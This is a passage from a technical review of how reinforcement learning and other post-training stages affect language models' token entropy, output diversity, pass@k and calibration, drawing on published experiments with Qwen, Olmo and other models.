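Most of the experiments on entropy collapse use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-based method described earlier, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives how an update changes the logits. If the model sampled a token with probability $p$ and advantage $A$, the update changes that token's logit in proportion to $(1-p)A$ and the logit of every other token $v$ in proportion to $-p_v A$. A positive advantage therefore raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse.

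A rare token gets a larger update when the model samples it, but the model seldom does. Averaged over many samples, the update is the token's probability times the amount by which its advantage exceeds the average at that position. A likely token therefore gains more than an equally good rare one.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, connect this to entropy. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

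$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln p(a),\; p(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

where $a$ ranges over the possible next tokens. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, break this down into four cases:

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
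| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In their formula, a token counts as likely if its surprise, $-\ln p$, is below the entropy at that position. The refusal example from earlier has an entropy of 0.89 nats, so the probability cutoff is $e^{-0.89}$, or 41%, and only "I" is likely. Rewarding "I" would lower the entropy, but rewarding "Sorry", at 20%, would raise it.

Entropy usually falls because base models are more often right when they are confident. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage stayed positive throughout the training of Qwen2.5-7B. It was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, where the model's most probable tokens were less reliable.

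Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. Without any intervention, entropy dropped sharply in all of them and then continued towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The curve $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$ fitted the relationship between performance $R$ and entropy $H$. They interpret this as an exchange of entropy for performance, with performance reaching a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero.

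The covariance formula explains changes in entropy better than it predicts them. Hao and colleagues compared its predictions with measured changes in token entropy in three Qwen models and found correlations between 0 and 0.05. They attribute the weak correlations to the formula's assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own formula reached correlations of about 0.4, which still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

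Experiments that remove some tokens from training give more direct evidence about the cause. Jin and colleagues trained one model without the negative-advantage tokens and another without the positive-advantage ones. Final entropy was 0.015 nats in the first and 0.88 in the second, although average accuracy on mathematics was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, narrowed the cause further by excluding only the tokens in correct answers that the model already gave a probability of at least 0.99. In three Qwen3 models, entropy then rose during training instead of falling. Much of the collapse therefore seems to come from reinforcing choices that the model was already making almost every time.

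### How clipping holds back unlikely tokens

The software usually generates a large batch of responses, splits it into smaller batches and updates the model after each one. After the first update, the model no longer matches the one that wrote the responses, so the later updates are "off-policy". To limit how far these updates move the model, the software computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It stops raising a positive-advantage token's probability once the ratio exceeds $1 + \varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, and stops lowering a negative-advantage token's probability once the ratio drops below $1 - \varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. Both $\varepsilon$ values are typically 0.2.

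This rule, known as clipping, affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token at 90% can never reach 1.2 times its old probability, so the upper limit does not affect it. A token at 1% hits the limit at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore slows the growth of rare tokens that led to good answers, and that growth would raise entropy. The lower limit slows the decline of rare tokens that led to bad answers. Hao and colleagues found that most clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run involved low-probability tokens.

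*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of clipping by analysing random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are good, so their direct effect on entropy averages out and only the effect of clipping remains. The upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. These directions depend on a few tokens holding most of the probability, as they do in pretrained language models. Park and colleagues could also control entropy in ordinary mathematics training by adjusting the two limits.

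### Experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Jin and colleagues tested several possible causes on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems, with 16 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, no truncation and no KL penalty. They then sampled 64 answers to each test question. The table gives averages over five math benchmarks.

| Training setting | Final token entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Questions solved at least once in 64 tries |
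|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Four updates | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ lowered to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
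| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

Final entropy differs more than thirtyfold between these settings, while accuracy stays between 42% and 45%. The clipping results match the theory. Raising the upper threshold let the probability of rare tokens increase more, and entropy ended higher than it started. Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ let training reduce the probability of rare tokens further, and the number of questions the model solved at least once ended slightly below that of the untrained model.

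Clipping is only part of the cause. With one update per batch, the new and old probabilities are the same, so clipping never applies, yet entropy still fell by two thirds. Extra off-policy updates made entropy fall faster under the default thresholds and rise faster with the higher upper threshold. They also raised rewards on the training problems, but accuracy on the test questions improved by less than one percentage point.

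Smaller training sets led to lower entropy, which ended at 0.118 nats with the full set and below 0.03 nats with 616 problems. To separate diversity from size, Jin and colleagues compared random subsets with equally large subsets drawn from a few clusters of similar problems. The clustered subsets gave lower entropy at four of the five sizes, but the difference was never more than 0.02 nats and it reversed at the fifth size, so the evidence that diversity itself affects entropy is fairly weak. Training on one clustered set of 616 problems gave an average accuracy of 45.1%, slightly above the 44.1% from the full set.

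The researchers also measured the model's entropy on the text of the prompts. This entropy fell faster and further on competition mathematics, which resembled the training data, than on general instructions. The result is only indirect evidence about responses, but it suggests that an auditor should not assume that a collapse in one domain extends equally to others.

### Training without collapse

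The last row of the table comes from entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for entropy to the training objective:

$$J_{\text{total}} = J + \alpha H$$

Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.001 and below had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve performance. In their tests, a KL penalty also stabilised entropy but made performance worse.

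Jin and colleagues used an adaptive entropy bonus, which applies only when entropy is below a target and has a coefficient that grows for as long as entropy stays there. They set the target at 0.366 nats, the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while average accuracy rose from 20.4% to 45.4%. This is strong evidence that a model does not have to give up entropy to improve. It does not contradict the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted, because that curve describes training without intervention. Jin and colleagues also found that models whose entropy had fallen further were worse calibrated.

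Other methods act on the tokens that cause the collapse. Cui and colleagues take a small share of tokens with very high covariance and either drop them from the update (Clip-Cov) or penalise changes to their probabilities (KL-Cov). Clip-Cov raised Qwen2.5-32B's average mathematics accuracy from 45.8% to 50.3%, and KL-Cov raised it to 52.2%. Du and colleagues exclude near-certain tokens only when entropy is below a target, which kept entropy stable in all three of their models.

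Some interventions backfire. One family of methods gives larger advantages to high-entropy tokens to encourage exploration. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up the collapse, because these tokens undergo the largest entropy changes in either direction. When Jin and colleagues tried one such method, final entropy was 0.017 nats, about the same as with no intervention. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems within 400 steps, as its responses ran up to the length limit and almost never gave a final answer in the required format.

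Lower entropy sometimes accompanies better performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting results, including a study in which minimising entropy improved performance. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, accuracy on coding problems tended to be higher when entropy was lower, even though the training data was all mathematics. Developers who care mainly about benchmark scores may therefore have little reason to prevent entropy collapse.

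Entropy collapse is common under default settings, but developers can avoid it without losing accuracy, at least in mathematics, where most of this evidence comes from. An auditor therefore has to measure a model's entropy and cannot infer it from the use of reinforcement learning.

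## How much diversity is lost, and at which training stage

An auditor who finds that a model's answers barely vary may want to know which stage of training narrowed them. Many people blame reinforcement learning. This habit dates from a 2022 dispute about an OpenAI model that turned out to have been trained without reinforcement learning.

### The 2022 dispute over mode collapse

In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher, janus, published the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. OpenAI had said little about how it trained the model, and janus speculated that RLHF was responsible. janus corrected the post after it emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a kind of SFT, but people continued to associate RLHF with mode collapse.

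*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that the model did not collapse to 97. Over four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones. The reply suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

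This was thin evidence, since it came from four prompts that all asked for a random number. A later addition to the reply noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did show lower entropy after RLHF, but still found no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

The writer Gwern objected that token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI had once over-trained a model to write positive text, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties. Such a model can have high entropy at each token and still reach the same kind of ending every time. Gwern also found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry.

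In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at temperature 1, then scored how much the outputs differed in their wording, embeddings and logical implications. They measured diversity within prompts by scoring each set of 16 outputs and averaging the scores, and diversity across prompts by scoring a pool of one output per prompt.

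Outputs for the same prompt were much less diverse after RLHF than after SFT. Diversity across prompts fell less, and only on some measures. The RLHF training included a KL penalty towards the SFT model, so the penalty does not protect diversity as well as assumed in the Conjecture reply. The RLHF models did, however, handle unfamiliar kinds of prompt better than the SFT models.

These results isolate the RLHF stage but don't show how much diversity SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity at each step of a controlled pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based steps affect token-level and output diversity differently. Both sides of the 2022 dispute could therefore have been partly right.

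### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of diversity loss by training stage. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks covering summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and contested values, with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

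| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both kept only about a third of the base model's diversity, and nearly all of the loss came before reinforcement learning. They went through the same kinds of training on different data. Two reasoning models wrote the examples for Think's SFT, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore argue that the stage at which diversity collapses depends more on the data than on the method.

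Instruct's SFT started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points, so this stage restored 24 points. That fits the idea that broader data helps, but retraining a collapsed model could have had some effect by itself, and no run changed only the data.

The figures also depend on the order of the stages, because an early stage has more diversity to remove. Instruct entered DPO with 62% of the base model's diversity and lost more than a third of that, while Think entered with 38% and lost about a tenth. Reinforcement learning then reduced Instruct's diversity by a further 5 points in the table, about an eighth of what was left. Losses on individual tasks can be much larger than the average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by 37 points, the largest loss at any single stage other than SFT.

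The 93% retained by RL-Zero is limited evidence that reinforcement learning is mostly harmless to diversity, because these models had not changed much in other ways either. The six RL-Zero models scored between 49.8% and 61.0% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On creative writing, for which they had no reward, they kept about all of the base model's diversity, and a judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's. More intensive reinforcement learning might have removed more diversity. The loss also varied with the type of reward. Training on instruction-following rewards preserved 99% of diversity on average, compared with 88% for code rewards.

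Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring diversity, so the figures cover only final answers. To test whether reasoning first was limiting the answers, they made the models answer directly. Accuracy fell by as much as 32% on some tasks, but diversity did not recover, so an auditor can't restore it by switching off the reasoning.

Khoriaty and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older Olmo 2, using their surprise-based diversity score. They drew ten responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 with no truncation. On 150 general instructions, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounted for about three quarters of that fall and RLVR for less than 3%. On 39 prompts from a novelty benchmark, SFT accounted for 63% of the fall and RLVR for 5%.

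The model, measure and temperature all differed from those in the Olmo 3 study, so RLVR's small share of the loss is unlikely to be the result of one particular method. SFT's share may be somewhat too high, because the base model received plain prompts while the later checkpoints received them in a chat format, which could explain part of the first drop.

### Lost errors and lost correct answers

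A model that stops making mistakes will also give less varied answers, which few people would consider harmful. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones. For example, if diversity fell by 0.20 over all responses and by 0.12 over correct ones, 60% of the fall would be lost variety among correct answers, and the rest would come from making fewer errors.

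| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The HumanEval figure probably understates the narrowing. Text embeddings are not very good at distinguishing programs, and Think's correct solutions were fairly similar on a measure of program structure.

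Losing diversity among correct answers weakens majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was already far more accurate, but the same pattern appeared at equal accuracy. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the other.

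Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the models' most frequent answer was often the misconception itself. An auditor who asks such a question 16 times and gets the same answer each time knows that the model is consistent, but the answer may still be wrong.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers who study RLVR usually measure lost variety by allowing a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

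$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Training can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@k. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, its accuracy is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, accuracy rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

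Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems, and the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25.

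To test whether low entropy was the cause, they also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the loss. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives, good and bad, and doesn't specifically bring back the solutions that training made unlikely. Two models with the same entropy can therefore differ in what they can produce.

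KL penalties did not reliably help either. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy was similar but pass@128 was much lower. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that pass@k often falls under RLVR, and argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the usual form of the penalty.

SFT looks better when judged by pass@k than by the answer diversity measured in the Olmo 3 study. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned version had clearly higher pass@k at every $k$. In Olmo 3, SFT on other models' reasoning caused the largest loss of diversity in final answers. Both results can hold because a model can learn to solve more problems while its answers to each one become less varied.

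Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not give a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacked. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think this goes too far. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, a rough estimate of its success rate is 1/8, which would make pass@256 almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, and it accounts for most updates in standard RLVR.

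Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the overall decline can hide real gains.

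The claim about saturation is a little too strong, since one success in eight attempts can be luck. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will succeed at least once in about 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%. Reinforcing such a rare success would still be useful.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for new abilities in 20 released models whose starting points had already learned to reason at length. Some of the apparent gains came from finishing within the token limit, and others from getting familiar problems right more often. Problems that the starting model had finished and failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed 3.5% of these wins. Eight attempts is a small number, but further attempts could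 only show that more of the gains were already within the starting model's reach.

The loss of variety can also spread to problems that the model hasn't solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the distinct answers that models gave to each question during training. On questions not yet answered correctly, a model trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer distinct answers than the base model did. The reward didn't favour any of those wrong answers, so the narrowing must have carried over from questions the model had solved. Auditors therefore can't assume that only rewarded behaviour becomes narrower.

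### Solutions the model no longer starts

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, so it doesn't measure how many other solutions have disappeared. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used the Countdown task, in which the model has to combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, because they could list every solution. They measured solution coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appear at least once in 320 samples, for one model trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and another trained with GRPO.

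| Checkpoint | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Coverage fell by 67% from an early peak at step 50 of the PPO run to step 275, but the final model still covered slightly more solutions than the untrained one. Zhou and Li start counting at step 50 because the untrained model rarely wrote its answers in a valid format. Early training apparently widened the range of usable answers by teaching the format, and later training narrowed it. Coverage also halved on the 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, so forgetting hard problems doesn't fully explain the later fall.

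Most of the loss happened at the first step of a solution, the choice of first number and operation. Zhou and Li measured how much the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of valid solutions fell during PPO training. The average fall was 4.50 nats per token up to the first operation and 0.28 afterwards. This resembles the early drop in the branching factor of aligned Llama models.

The model could still complete many of the solutions that it no longer started. Zhou and Li found 28 first steps that had led to solutions at step 50 but never did in 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied the first number and operation, the step-275 model reached a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% at step 50. A few supplied tokens thus revealed an ability that an auditor would have missed in hundreds of samples. Countdown solutions are very short, though, so a longer or more complex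 behaviour might be harder to recover.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased coverage only from 11.1% to 12.7%. Mixing some of the later layers' weights with those from step 50 gave 15.2% coverage with no loss of accuracy.

Zhou and Li then measured the entropy of the first calculation in each solution on six ordinary mathematics benchmarks. In Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR directly from the base model, this entropy fell by 30% at 7 billion parameters and 41% at 14 billion. In Olmo 3, it was 1.19 nats after SFT, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after RLVR, while accuracy rose from 45% to 61%. Earlier fine-tuning may therefore help preserve variety during RLVR, but the two model families differ in too many other ways to be sure. The Olmo measurements also start after SFT, so they exclude any loss during SFT itself.

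### How much of the narrowing belongs to reinforcement learning

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of narrowing. In the Olmo models, SFT and DPO caused most of the loss of variety in final answers. RLVR, the last stage, accounted for 5 of the 66 points that Olmo 3 Instruct lost (about 8%) and for 2–5% of the loss in Olmo 2. Olmo 3 Think regained a little variety during RLVR.

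RLVR has a much larger effect on how a model solves mathematics problems. In the earlier experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLVR alone reduced token entropy by two thirds or more under default clipping. It also reduced the number of different solutions and, in many cases, pass@k. Longer training seems to increase these losses, so RLVR may account for a larger share of the lost diversity than it did in Olmo when developers run this stage for much longer.

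The loss from preference training falls somewhere in between. RLHF clearly reduced diversity in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues, and DPO lowered Olmo 3 Instruct's diversity by 23 points. But the Olmo developers used DPO where others use RLHF, so these studies do not show how much of the loss each stage would cause in a full pipeline with RLHF.

The training signal may affect how much diversity is lost more than the algorithm does. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side increasingly dominant, including on topics not in the training data, and made the models harder to steer to the other side with instructions. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the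 first pass through the data. For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues calculated the update exactly from two answer options instead of sampling responses, so their version leaves out the sampling effects that help cause collapse in ordinary reinforcement learning.

None of the diversity figures for Olmo 3 can show what happened to rare outputs. If a response has a probability of one in 10,000, a set of 16 samples has a 0.16% chance of including it. Together, the decoding settings of temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 can reduce that chance to zero by removing an unlikely token, as in the refusal example. Even with unlimited samples at temperature 1, such a response would change the average embedding distance by only about 0.0002, while the measured average fell from 0.32 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.12 for Think. That fall could have occurred whether training eliminated the response, left its probability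 unchanged or made it ten times as common.

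## How fine-tuning affects calibration

A consistent answer can still be wrong, so an auditor also needs to know whether to trust a model's confidence. That depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

### Three kinds of confidence

Confidence can mean the probability a model assigns to its response, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, or a percentage the model states in its reply. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, sort existing methods of measuring confidence into these three classes. An auditor needs access to log-probabilities for the first but only text for the other two.

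A response's probability, the share of samples that give the same answer, and the model's stated confidence can all differ. Suppose a model always names Canberra as Australia's capital, spreads its replies evenly over ten wordings, and adds that it is 80% sure. Each response then has a probability of 10%, while the sample share is 100% and the stated confidence is 80%. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that response probabilities reflect how likely the text is, not how likely the answer is to be right. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but does not fix this problem.

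### Calibration error and ranking

A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers sort $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compare each group's average confidence $c(B_m)$ with its accuracy $a(B_m)$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

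$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|a(B_m) - c(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 60% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.13.

The ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, and it can improve just because accuracy rises. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so it would look better calibrated after learning to solve more problems. Ma and colleagues therefore also report a positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their formula, the PCE is 0.09 in the example and can never exceed the ECE. Many of their reported PCE values exceed the ECE, so they probably averaged over only the answers in those groups, which would give 0.15 in the example.

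How well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones is separate from how well it is calibrated. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in finding the errors. Conversely, an equally accurate model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one ranks perfectly but is badly overconfident.

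### What a correctness reward does to sampling frequencies

Suppose a model meets many yes-or-no questions that it cannot tell apart, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. If it answers "yes" a share $q$ of the time, its expected reward for correctness is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" otherwise, and a model answers "yes" with probability $q$. Pretraining rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which averages $0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1-q)$ and is highest at $q = 0.7$. If reinforcement learning gives one point for each right answer, the model averages 0.58 points at $q = 0.7$ and 0.70 if it always answers "yes", so training pushes $q$ towards 1.

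An auditor who sampled the base model repeatedly would see "yes" about 70% of the time and could estimate the model's uncertainty from that frequency. After training to the optimum, every sample would be "yes". The reward would be higher, but the sampling frequencies would no longer indicate how often "yes" is right. The model may still represent that information internally or be able to state it, but a reward for correctness does not encourage either.

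*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

### Calibration after instruction and preference training

GPT-4 is the best-known example of a model that lost calibration during post-training, the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration before and after this stage. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's answer probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match worse.

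*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had earlier reported the same problem in a model trained with RLHF. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed calibration on several tasks. At that setting, a probability of 95% on one of two options falls to about 76%. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature could not correct.

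In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the measure of confidence, instead of answer probabilities. On trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. Many fine-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

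Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration through the pretraining loss. If a model put 70% probability on its top answers but only 60% of them were right, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of those answers. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell in advance which answer it is likely to give. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. It is still a conjecture that pretraining finds these improvements, though the experiments support it.

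The same argument applies to SFT, which uses the pretraining objective, but not to DPO or reinforcement learning. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. The paper's abstract attributes the worse calibration to reinforcement learning, but its only comparison that separates the training stages is this one, which tests DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared four methods and also found that DPO models were the worst calibrated.

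SFT can harm calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly, and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. The damage grew with longer fine-tuning and was worse with poorly distributed synthetic data. So which stage harms calibration seems to depend on the training data and the model, as does which stage reduces diversity.

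Post-training can also improve calibration. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions, at every size and for three ways of estimating confidence. Base models follow instructions less reliably, which may explain part of the difference where researchers asked the models to state their confidence. Still, the result shows that fine-tuning does not always make calibration worse.

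An auditor with access to a base model may be able to reverse some of the loss of calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a pretrained model to adjust a post-trained model's confidence, without needing the right answers. With a small model from another developer as the reference, the method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%. It also reduced the ECE of a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions.

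Reasoning before answering also affects calibration. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason through mathematics problems, the models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more common than the others. Fine-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems. An answer that appears in 60% of samples can therefore be more or less likely to be correct depending on whether the model reasons first.

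### Calibration after RLVR

Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after RLVR. Before training, correct responses generally had a higher average log-probability per token. Training with GRPO raised the average for both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap, so high probability became weaker evidence that a response was correct.

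Overconfidence also varied with the weight on an entropy bonus. It was greatest at a weight of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, and decreased as the weight rose to 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The severity of entropy collapse followed a similar order. The comparison uses distributions of log-probabilities, so it shows how well probability separates right from wrong responses but does not give a calibration error.

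Ma and colleagues measured calibration directly. They used GRPO on mathematics to train the version of Qwen3-8B that does not produce long reasoning, then tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, including competition problems. The table gives the averages for two kinds of confidence.

| Confidence and stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
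| Response probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated percentage, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated percentage, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues point to the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362 as evidence that RLVR worsens calibration. When confidence was measured by response probabilities, overconfidence increased and ranking got worse, but ECE fell because accuracy rose. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, both PCE and ECE fell, but AUROC dropped almost to chance. An auditor could therefore describe the same trained model as better or worse calibrated, depending on the metric.

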